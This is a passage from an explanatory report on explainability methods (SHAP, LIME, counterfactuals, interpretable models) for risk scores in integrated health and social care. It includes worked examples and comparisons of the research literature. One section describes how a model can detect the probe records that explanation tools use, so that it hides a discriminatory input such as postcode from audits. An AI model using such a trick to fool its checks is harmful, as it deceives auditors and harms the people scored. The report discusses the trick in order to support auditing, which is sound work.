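| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.25 |
| L | 0.12 |
| M | 0.15 |
| A and L | 0.33 |
| A and M | 0.32 |
| L and M | 0.18 |
| A, L and M | 0.45 |

For "A and M", the method keeps her admission and medicines and fills in "lives alone" from other people's records. The model gives 0.45 if she lives alone and 0.26 if she does not. Since 30% of people in the service live alone, the average is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.26, or about 0.32.

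The method then adds the three facts one at a time and notes how much each changes the average. The result depends on the order:

| Order | A adds | L adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, L, M | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| A, M, L | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| L, A, M | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| L, M, A | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| M, A, L | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| M, L, A | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.203** | **0.068** | **0.078** |

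Living alone adds 0.02 when it comes first and 0.13 when it comes last, because in this model it adds more for someone who has recently been in hospital. No order is more correct than another, so the method averages each factor's contribution over all six. The three averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.35.

The general formula gives the same result without listing every order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

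Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average output when the inputs in the set S have her values. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For living alone:

⅓ (0.12 − 0.10) + ⅙ (0.33 − 0.25) + ⅙ (0.18 − 0.15) + ⅓ (0.45 − 0.32) = 0.068

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up shares, only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, and an absent input must get nothing. The third condition is that if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's share must not fall.

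These conditions determine how to divide the 0.35, but not whom to compare the woman with. If the tool compared her with the 300 people selected for a case manager, and their average score was 0.40, there would be only 0.05 to divide. Neither comparison is wrong, but a case manager needs to know which one the tool used.

### When there are too many inputs

Three inputs give eight combinations, while a model with 48 inputs, like the one Clalit uses to predict hospitalisation, gives about 280 trillion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast for every model as inputs are added. SHAP tools therefore usually approximate the values.

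One shortcut is to average over perhaps a thousand of the possible orders, drawn at random. Another, which the usual tools take, is to fill in the facts not yet fixed from anyone in the data, as if the inputs were independent of each other. The model may then have to score people who could hardly exist, such as a man of 25 with dementia and ten medicines. Ideally, the method would use only people who resemble the woman in the facts already fixed, but this is hard to estimate.

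Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, estimates all the shares together. It switches random sets of inputs on and off, records the output each time, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. A set with s of the n inputs switched on has the weight:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

C(n, s) is the number of different sets of that size. With 48 inputs, a set with one input switched on has a weight of 1/48, while a set with 24 switched on has almost none. The individual sets with the most weight are those with only a few inputs switched on or nearly all of them. With these weights, a regression on all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values, and a regression on a sample approximates them. Lundberg and Lee found that this takes fewer runs of the model than estimating each share separately.

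Other versions make use of the model's structure. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists Linear SHAP for linear models, Tree SHAP for models built from decision trees and Deep SHAP for neural networks. The linear case is easy to do by hand if the inputs are independent:

share of an input = its weight × (the person's value − the average value)

If living alone adds 0.4 to the log-odds in a linear model and 30% of people live alone, the factor's share is 0.4 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.28 for someone who lives alone and −0.12 for someone who does not. These shares are in log-odds, so a case manager who read 0.28 as 28 percentage points of risk would greatly overestimate the effect. A screen that shows such numbers needs to give the unit or convert them.

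### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is based on the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but fairly simple for cases similar to the one being explained. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It then runs the model on each copy and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

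The simple model g is the one that minimises:

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here x is the original case, z is an altered copy and f is the complex model. The squared term measures how far the simple model is from the complex one. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a rule that the explanation may use at most six inputs. The weight πₓ(z) is:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. For the woman there are only eight possible versions of the record. If D² is the number of changed facts and σ is 1, the calculation starts from these values:

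| Version of her record | Facts changed | Model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| does not live alone | 1 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| few medicines | 1 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| no recent admission | 1 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| does not live alone, few medicines | 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| no admission, does not live alone | 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| no admission, few medicines | 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
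| all three changed | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The best-fitting linear model is:

g = −0.058 + 0.239 A + 0.124 L + 0.123 M

A, L and M are each 1 if the fact matches her record and 0 if it does not. The recent admission again ranks first. For the woman, the simple model gives 0.43 and the real model gives 0.45, because LIME does not require its terms to add up to the real model's output. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes this as an important difference from SHAP. If she did not live alone, the simple model would give 0.30, right at the cut-off, while the real model would give 0.26.

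The explanation also depends on settings that somebody has to choose. If all eight versions had equal weight, the figure for living alone would fall from 0.12 to 0.08. If the penalty allowed only two inputs, the explanation would leave out her medicines, although they count for almost exactly as much as living alone.

When a model has many inputs, LIME draws a random sample of altered copies, so a second run can give a somewhat different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is far from linear even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

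### What would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For the woman, the explanation could be: "Your score was 0.45 because you are recorded as living alone. If you were recorded as living with someone, it would be 0.26." That is below the cut-off of 0.30, so she would not have been offered a case manager.

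To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered record x′ that stays close to the real record x but brings the output near a target y′:

minimise over x′: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target, and the second penalises changing the record. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by the field's typical variation:

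d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values in field k from the field's median. If it is 2 for the number of medicines, going from ten to six is a distance of 4/2 = 2. This distance favours changing only a few fields, which keeps the explanation short. It needs adapting for yes-or-no fields, because their median absolute deviation is zero unless exactly half the people have a "yes".

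A decision often has more than one counterfactual. The woman's score would also fall below the cut-off if she took few medicines (0.28) or had no recent admission (0.15). Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, since the smallest change is not always the most useful to know about.

A counterfactual is also better than Shapley values for checking whether a mistaken entry affected the decision, because it changes only that entry and keeps the rest of the record the same. If the woman's record is changed to say that she does not live alone, the model's output falls from 0.45 to 0.26. Living alone has a share of only 0.068, but this is an average over many combinations of known and unknown facts. Subtracting it from 0.45 would wrongly suggest that she would still be well above the cut-off if the entry were corrected.

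Neither result is advice. If the woman stopped taking her heart tablets, her score might fall below the cut-off while her real risk rose. The model learned that people with many medicines go into hospital more often, presumably mainly because they are more ill, but it did not learn what happens when somebody stops taking them. Moving in with a relative might or might not make her safer, and it would probably change other things that the calculation holds constant, such as her address and her hours of home help. Wachter and colleagues deliberately do not use a causal model, because an accurate one is hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They accept that an expert choosing a treatment might need one.

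They also see counterfactuals as a way for people to check their own data. For example, the woman could notice if the system had wrongly recorded whether she lives alone, even if she doesn't understand the model.

### Similar cases and heatmaps

A system can also explain a score by showing people with similar records and what happened to them. The case manager might see 20 earlier clients who resembled the woman, nine of whom had an emergency admission. Many professionals will find this easier to discuss than a list of shares. But somebody has to define similarity, and clients who match her in age and illnesses may differ in whether anyone checks on them. If the complex model does not use these cases to calculate its score, they may also explain little about how it reached 0.45.

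A heatmap colours the parts of an image that affected the output, but it doesn't show how the model used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a dog whose heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". Heatmaps matter more for diagnosis than for the risk scores used in integrated care. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) reviewed 89 publications and found that text and health records made up the largest part, while images were more common in diagnosis.

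### Reading the asthma error in the model

The pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk came from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which patients might die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the mistake was found. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one of those rules was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

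The pattern was real, because intensive care had improved the survival of patients with asthma. A system that used this pattern to send people home would have withheld the intensive care that produced it.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have repaired this one error, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar errors that they did not know about. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive care, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. The project team chose logistic regression, in which the researchers could see and change the weight for asthma.

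Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. They used records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, of whom about 11% died. The model has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, which a doctor can look at as a graph. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model has 46 single inputs and ten pairs, and a patient's score is the sum of the values read off these 56 graphs.

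The AUROC was as good as that of models nobody can read, or close to it:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Curves for single inputs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The asthma error appeared again, this time in a graph. An expert can set the graph to zero, which treats asthma as harmless, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, which relies on the expert's estimate. Neither repair recovers the true risk of an untreated patient with asthma, because the data contain few such patients. The repaired model may look less accurate when tested on the hospital's records, since patients with asthma did well in those too. A service that judged models only by such a test could therefore prefer the dangerous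 original.

In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded value in that range. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal.

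Caruana (2017) later said in a talk that even a model trained on data from a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95, is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports the requirement that an expert understand the model. It also shows that the expert needs medical knowledge to recognise the error, because the asthma graph looks no stranger than the others to someone who does not know the disease.

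### The case for interpretable models, and the case against

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to black boxes. She thinks this rarely sacrifices accuracy when the data consist of meaningful fields, such as age or number of admissions. She also argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because one that was would make the original model unnecessary. If explanations are right in 90% of cases, users cannot tell whether the one they have is among the 10% that are wrong.

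Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped explain them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS may not use race, and that its scores may be linked to race only because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs and still include inputs the model never used.

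Complicated models also need more data entry. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past offences, is as accurate as COMPAS. Care assessments can be just as long, so the same argument applies.

Other researchers see more use for complex models. Lundberg and Lee start from the view that these models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Markus and colleagues take a middle position. They say that a trade-off sometimes occurs, and that explanations take time to design and use, which may not be worthwhile for a model with little impact or a well-proven record. Ribeiro and colleagues want a method that can explain any model, so that developers can compare different types before choosing one. Wachter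 and colleagues suggest that one relevant fact may be more useful to a person who wants to challenge a decision than the logic of the whole system.

For predictions from structured records, the evidence favours Rudin, though not in every case. In *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool*, Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues (2025) developed models that predict which treatment a cancer team will choose. They avoided deep learning, partly because they thought it too opaque for such decisions. On 978 patients from a second hospital, logistic regression predicted the main treatment choice as well as two more complex methods, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.891 and 0.887. For palliative treatment, it did worse than the best complex method, with 0.711 against 0.742. The final tool also explains its predictions, a feature that came out of workshops with clinicians and patient representatives.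 But it explains what the team would probably decide, which may differ from what is best for the patient.

Readable models become harder to read as they grow. The readmission model in the study by Caruana and colleagues had almost 4,000 inputs. It gave one patient a predicted risk of 93%. The patient had been an inpatient 40 times, including 19 times in the past year, and four counts of past stays together added 1.1 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. This explanation is helpful but incomplete. The patient's log-odds were about 5 above those of the average patient, and the six largest terms shown account for only 1.5 of this. Each of these terms is faithful to the model, but the rest of the difference must come from many other terms that no doctor is likely to read.

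Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations matters more for some uses than for others. If a case manager uses an explanation to decide which entries to check, a misleading one may lead her to make an unnecessary phone call. If a council uses it to justify cutting someone's home care, the person may spend months contesting a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A readable model is much safer in the second case, but not every task can be done with one. For example, a language model that drafts letters can't be reduced to a few dozen graphs.

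### Which errors an explanation can expose

The easiest error to find is a wrong input. Suppose the explanation for the woman of 78 lists "lives alone" as a reason for her score, but her home-care worker knows that the woman's sister moved in last spring. The worker can report the mistake, and the corrected record gives a score of 0.26, which is below the cut-off. The service must then decide whether the woman still needs a case manager for reasons that the score leaves out. A hospital doctor reading the same explanation would probably not notice the mistake, so in integrated care it matters which professional reads it.

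The care worker can only correct what the explanation shows. If it lists only the two largest inputs, it leaves out the medicines, and nobody notices that the software has counted two medicines twice.

An explanation can also reveal that a model relies on irrelevant information. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look accurate in testing but fail with new patients. An explanation would list the number among the reasons for a prediction, and anyone reading it could see the mistake. A doctor could notice the asthma error in the same way, on reading that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk.

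An explanation cannot reveal a fact that the model never received. Suppose the woman has fallen twice this month and told only her home-care worker. The system has no field for falls, so no method can give them a share, and no counterfactual can mention them. The care worker might notice that falls are missing from the explanation's short list of factors, but she could not tell from it whether the model ignores falls or gives them little weight. With an interpretable model, she could check the complete list of inputs. Rudin makes the same point about judges, who may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime.

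A wrong target can be just as hard to see in an explanation of a single decision. For the care-management algorithm that predicted costs, the reasons for a score would have looked sensible, such as several chronic illnesses and high spending in the previous year. The algorithm did not use race, so changing only a patient's race in a counterfactual would not have changed the score. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect that large-scale statistics will usually be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias, and a statistical comparison exposed the bias in this algorithm.

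Explanations also help only when someone looks at the score. The 72-year-old man with a score of 0.04 had been in hospital after a serious fall, but his record showed no recent admission. An explanation would list the lack of a recent admission among the reasons for his low score, and his daughter or district nurse could correct the error at once. But the service has no reason to open the file of someone it considers healthy, so nobody would ask them.

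## Which explanation tools are the most comprehensive, and where they fail

SHAP is the explanation tool a service is most likely to encounter when buying software for integrated care. It is more comprehensive than most alternatives because it explains individual scores, works with almost any model, and lets analysts combine many of these explanations to describe the whole model. But there is no agreed test for ranking these tools by comprehensiveness, and SHAP's figures can mislead readers even when they are calculated correctly.

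### What people mean by "comprehensive"

SHAP is often praised for specific strengths, but this does not mean that it answers every question about a model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reports that many people consider it the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. Li (2026), in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, calls it one of the most theoretically grounded methods.

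In one sense, a tool is comprehensive if it explains both single decisions and the whole model. *A comparative approach of machine learning models to predict attrition*, a study of a diabetes programme, attributes SHAP's popularity to this coverage. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023) describes how analysts get the whole-model view by plotting the SHAP values for everyone in the data together. However, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against using SHAP to show the general relationship between an input and the predicted risk, and names other plots for that purpose.

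A summary of shares combines the size of an input's effect with how common the input is. Suppose that in a linear model living alone adds 0.4 to the log-odds and applies to 30% of people, while homelessness adds 2.0 and applies to 1%. If analysts average the size of everyone's shares, living alone gets 0.17 and homelessness 0.04. Living alone then looks four times as important, although homelessness raises an affected person's log-odds five times as much.

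Others use "comprehensive" to mean that the explanation accounts for the whole score. *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024) describes SHAP's division as exact and fair. For the woman of 78, the three shares do add up to 0.35, the gap between her score and the average. But taken one at a time, the three facts raise the average score by only 0.15, 0.02 and 0.05, a total of 0.22. The other 0.13 comes from combinations, such as living alone after a recent admission, and the three shares don't show this. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that Shapley values come from economics, where costs are additive, and calls for more evidence to justify their use in real clinical care.

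SHAP and LIME both work with any model, and *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* gives this as one reason SHAP is widely used. To do this, both methods have to run the model many times, which is why *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes LIME as needing a lot of computation.

It is hard for an explanation tool to cover everything users want to ask. A case manager may want to know which entry to check, while a patient may want to know what would have changed the decision. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, one clinician called a SHAP display "comprehensive yet clear", but others found it incomplete.

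Finally, "comprehensive" can mean that researchers used several tools at once. *A comprehensive explainable AI approach for enhancing transparency and interpretability* (El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP, LIME and ELI5, a software library for inspecting models, to stroke prediction. It states that the features it identified are statistically linked to stroke and may not cause it. Trelles and colleagues found that depression studies using both SHAP and LIME reported more accurate models, but they attribute this to greater rigour overall. They are surely right, since an explanation made after the output cannot improve it.

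The four main approaches compare as follows:

| | SHAP | LIME | Counterfactuals | Interpretable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains one decision | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Describes the whole model | indirectly, by combining many explanations | poorly | no | yes |
| Parts add up to the output | yes | only roughly | gives no parts | yes, if the model is a sum |
| Works with an existing model | yes | yes | yes | no, it replaces the model |
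| Question it answers best | What moved this score away from the average? | Which inputs matter for similar records? | What would have changed the decision? | How did the model calculate the score? |

By these criteria, an interpretable model is the most comprehensive choice if it is accurate enough, and SHAP is the broadest tool for a model that the service cannot replace. Evidence from people with several long-term conditions partly supports choosing simpler models. The University of Oxford's *Healthcare AI has a trust problem* reports tests on 2.8 million patient records, in which older methods often matched or beat deep learning. The older method for predicting death was logistic regression, which people can read. The one for predicting hospitalisation, which is closer to the invented service's task, was gradient boosting. It combines many decision trees and usually still needs a tool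 such as SHAP.

### How often researchers use each tool

SHAP is the most widely used explanation tool in the research literature. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* found it in 63 of 76 publications (83%), against nine (12%) for LIME. Among 58 studies of explainable AI in chronic disease, 46.5% used SHAP and 25.8% used LIME. Fifty of these studies were about prediction, six about managing a disease and only two about treatment, so most of this experience covers only one part of integrated care.

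These reviews included only studies that explained their models, which makes explanation seem more common than it is. Broader reviews of prediction models found explanation methods in a smaller share of studies. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) found them in 22 of 65 studies, with SHAP used in 21 and LIME in one. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) found an explicit explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies of kidney disease.

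An explanation tool's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. Trelles and colleagues noticed that many depression studies justified their choice of prediction algorithm by its reputation rather than a solid comparison. Researchers may likewise choose SHAP because reviewers expect it and free software makes it easy to run. In the health-record review, all but two publications applied explanation methods only to the final model, so the methods rarely helped anyone choose between models.

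### Toolkits that bundle several methods

Software toolkits let developers run several explanation methods through one interface. Six of them are well known:

| Toolkit | Developer | Main strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | a wide range, including explanations of the data and rule-based models |
| InterpretML | Microsoft | readable models made of curves, like the later pneumonia model, alongside SHAP and LIME |
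| Alibi | Seldon | counterfactuals and if-then rules |
| DALEX | researchers in Warsaw | comparing several models with the same plots |
| Captum | Meta | attributions for neural networks built with the PyTorch library |
| OmniXAI | Salesforce | tables, images, text and time series in one package |

AI Explainability 360 and OmniXAI nominally offer the widest range of explanation methods, but their main releases date from 2023 or earlier. Developers released new versions of DALEX in 2024 and of InterpretML and Captum in 2025. In January 2024 Seldon moved Alibi to a licence that requires payment for use in live systems. A service should check the date of the latest release before adopting a toolkit, because an abandoned one may stop working when other software changes. For a service with structured records, InterpretML is probably the best starting point, since it can produce a readable model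 as well as explain an unreadable one.

None of these packages settles which explanation to believe when two methods disagree.

### Different methods, different reasons

The methods already disagree about the woman of 78, even though her model has only three inputs:

| | Recent admission | Lives alone | Many medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP share | 0.203 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| LIME weight | 0.239 | 0.124 | 0.123 |
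| Fall in score if only this fact changes | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The recent admission ranks first in all three rows. SHAP ranks her medicines above living alone, while the other two rows reverse that order, LIME only narrowly. The rankings differ because each row measures something different, not because of an arithmetic error.

All three facts were necessary for the decision, because changing any one of them takes her below the cut-off. Yet the SHAP shares suggest that the admission counted about three times as much as either of the other two.

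An anchor would show this. It is an if-then rule listing facts that guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are, and for her it would have to contain all three. *Explainable AI*, a review of methods, describes a user study in which people applied anchors more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations.

Some researchers treat agreement between explanation methods as confirmation. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compares the five highest-ranked inputs from SHAP and LIME, on the view that a signal is more reliable if both find it. In Li's study of 2,169 patients, the two methods agreed completely on the top three inputs for predicting heart failure risk. But the model was a logistic regression, which had outperformed the more complex models. SHAP and LIME were both approximating weights that anyone could have read directly from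 the model, so their agreement is little evidence of how they would perform on a model that nobody can read. They also share a weakness, since both feed altered records to the same model.

SHAP can explain the same score differently if the reference population changes. For example, a linear model might add 0.03 to the log-odds for each year of age. If the software compares the woman with everyone in the service, whose average age is 65, her age has a share of 0.03 × (78 − 65) = +0.39. If it compares her with the 300 people selected for a case manager, whose average age is 82, the share is 0.03 × (78 − 82) = −0.12. Her age raises her risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other, while her score stays the same. A hospital and a council that each use their own clients as the reference could therefore give her opposite explanations.

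Random sampling also makes explanations vary. If the software estimates the woman's SHAP shares from ten random orders of her three facts, living alone will get a larger share than her medicines in roughly three runs out of ten, although its exact share is smaller. With a thousand orders, this would almost never happen. LIME's explanations also vary from run to run, and according to the hepatitis study, they vary more when one outcome is rare, as emergency admissions are in the invented service.

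### Two copies of the same fact

Integrated care records often contain the same fact twice. Suppose the hospital and the council both record whether a person lives alone, and their entries always match. A simple model uses only the hospital's entry (input 1) and outputs 1 if the person lives alone and 0 if not. If half the population lives alone, the average output is 0.5. The output for someone who lives alone is therefore 0.5 above average, and this difference is what an explanation tool has to divide between the two entries.

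Statisticians call the usual shortcut, which fills in unknown facts from anyone in the data, the interventional form of SHAP. The conditional form uses only people who match the facts already known. The two forms differ in one line:

| Facts held at the person's values | Interventional form | Conditional form |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hospital's entry | 1 | 1 |
| council's entry | 0.5 | 1 |
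| both | 1 | 1 |

If only the council's entry is known, the interventional form fills in the hospital's entry at random and gets an average of 0.5. The conditional form averages over only the people the council records as living alone. The hospital records all of them as living alone too, so the average is 1.

Each share is the average of what an entry adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In the interventional form, the results are:

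hospital's entry: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

council's entry: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

In the conditional form, they are:

hospital's entry: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

council's entry: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

Each pair of shares adds up to 0.5. The interventional shares show which entries the model uses, while the conditional shares show which entries are informative about the output. The council's entry is fully informative even though the model never uses it.

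The interventional form is better here for finding errors. If the person's sister moves in and a social worker corrects the council's entry, the score does not change, although someone reading the conditional shares would have expected it to fall. The interventional form's drawback is that it runs the model on people who do not exist, in this case those recorded as living alone by only one of the two organisations.

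In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues defend SHAP against the charge that having more than one form makes it arbitrary. The group, which includes SHAP's creators Lundberg and Lee, argues that the right form depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the relationships in the data. This is reasonable, but the user has to know which form the software used, and a list of each input's share of the prediction rarely includes that information.

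Shares also depend on which inputs the developer chose to include, as *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) points out. Suppose a new version of the model takes the average of ten identical entries for living alone. Each entry now has a share of 0.05 in either form. The person and her score are unchanged, but a screen that shows only the largest reasons might leave out living alone.

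### Hiding an input from an explanation

A developer could use such copies to make an embarrassing input look unimportant. A more effective trick is to include a detector in the model that recognises the artificial records SHAP and LIME rely on, so that the model can treat those records differently.

A system that sets home-care hours could take account of postcode for real people but use only age and mobility for records that look artificial. An explanation built mostly from artificial records would then list age and mobility, while postcode, which in this example is closely linked to ethnicity in the district, continued to affect people's hours. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this method with models that discriminated by race on real records while the explanations pointed to harmless inputs.

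A supplier would have to do this on purpose, which is probably rare. But because it is possible, a council accused of discrimination cannot clear itself with the supplier's own SHAP plots. An auditor should compare the hours given to real people with similar needs but different postcodes, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score.

### What the mathematics rules out

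The failures so far depend on settings or on dishonesty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It applies to methods, such as SHAP, that divide the difference between a model's output and a baseline into shares for each input, and that explain a sum of two models by adding the models' explanations. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks are, these shares may be no better than guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in an input.

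Suppose two models predict admission from the number of medicines a person takes and nothing else. Both have an average output of 0.10, and both give 0.45 to a person who takes ten medicines. With an 11th medicine, the first model's output rises to 0.50 and the second's falls to 0.40. Yet the number of medicines has the same share, 0.35, in both models, because the only input must receive the whole difference between the output for ten medicines and the average.

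Someone who sees only the 0.35 cannot tell the two models apart. If they say "the score would rise" with probability q, they are right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. Across the two models, they are therefore right half the time on average, the same as if they had tossed a coin. Running the model once with 11 medicines shows whether the score rises. Bilodeau and colleagues also find that running the model directly can do better than attributions once the user has a definite question.

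The theorem shows that SHAP can be as bad as guessing for some models in a large class. It does not show that this is usual for the models that services have, and for a linear model the shares do reveal the direction of change. But for a complex model, nobody can tell from the shares alone whether they are any better than a guess.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attack Shapley values from another side in *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of facts that is enough to guarantee the output. They then construct models in which an irrelevant input gets a larger share than a relevant one. An invented model with two inputs has the same fault:

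| | Lives alone | Lives with someone |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a case manager** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **No case manager** | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Each of the four groups contains a quarter of the population, so the average score is 0.35. A man who has a case manager and lives alone gets 0.40. Anyone with a case manager gets that score, whether or not they live alone.

SHAP's calculation reverses this. If the case manager comes first, the average rises from 0.35 to 0.40, and living alone then adds nothing. If living alone comes first, the average rises from 0.35 to 0.45, and the case manager then lowers it to 0.40. The effects of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel out, so the case manager gets a share of zero. Living alone gets 0.05, the average of 0.10 and zero.

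SHAP measures how far each input moves the average output, not which inputs guarantee a given output. A score of zero can therefore be correct by SHAP's definition even when the input matters, but it can mislead in practice because a case manager who sees a zero will conclude that the input did not matter.

Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) have narrowed their criticism of SHAP. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, they argue that the payoff SHAP divides is at fault, and that Shapley's rule for dividing it can stay. In the example, the payoff could instead be the chance that the output is exactly 0.40. That chance is 0.5 if nothing is known or only that the man lives alone, and it is 1 once the case manager is known. The case manager then gets the whole increase of 0.5 and living alone gets zero.

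### Testing an explanation before relying on it

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with three formal properties. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that they did not directly measure its faithfulness. Measuring faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with how the model behaves.

The most common test changes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. A faithful ranking should produce a large fall. For the woman of 78, which tool does better depends on how many inputs the tester changes. When facts are changed one at a time, living alone matters more than her medicines, which matches LIME's ranking. When the top two are changed together, SHAP does better, because its pair (admission and medicines) lowers the score to 0.07, while LIME's pair (admission and living alone) lowers it only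 to 0.12. A supplier could report whichever version favours its product, so a service should choose the test before it sees the results.

Another test replaces what the model has learned with random numbers, which should completely change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps, which means those heatmaps depended on the input image and hardly at all on the model.

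*Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* describes how researchers asked anaesthetists whether SHAP explanations made clinical sense. A doctor can recognise an implausible reason, but a plausible one may still not be what the model used. For instance, a doctor would readily accept "lives alone" as a reason even if the model had used only the number of medicines.

Stability is easier to test. The service can explain the same record 20 times, then make a trivial change, such as raising a blood pressure reading by one point, and explain it again. If the leading reasons change while the score does not, staff should not repeat them to the patient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. In the invented service, these patients have scores around 0.30 and are also the most likely to question the decision.

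*Explainable AI* describes a version of LIME that replaces random sampling with fixed groups of similar records. This version gave more consistent explanations on three medical datasets, but consistent explanations can still be wrong. The review also cites a mathematical analysis showing that poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important inputs.

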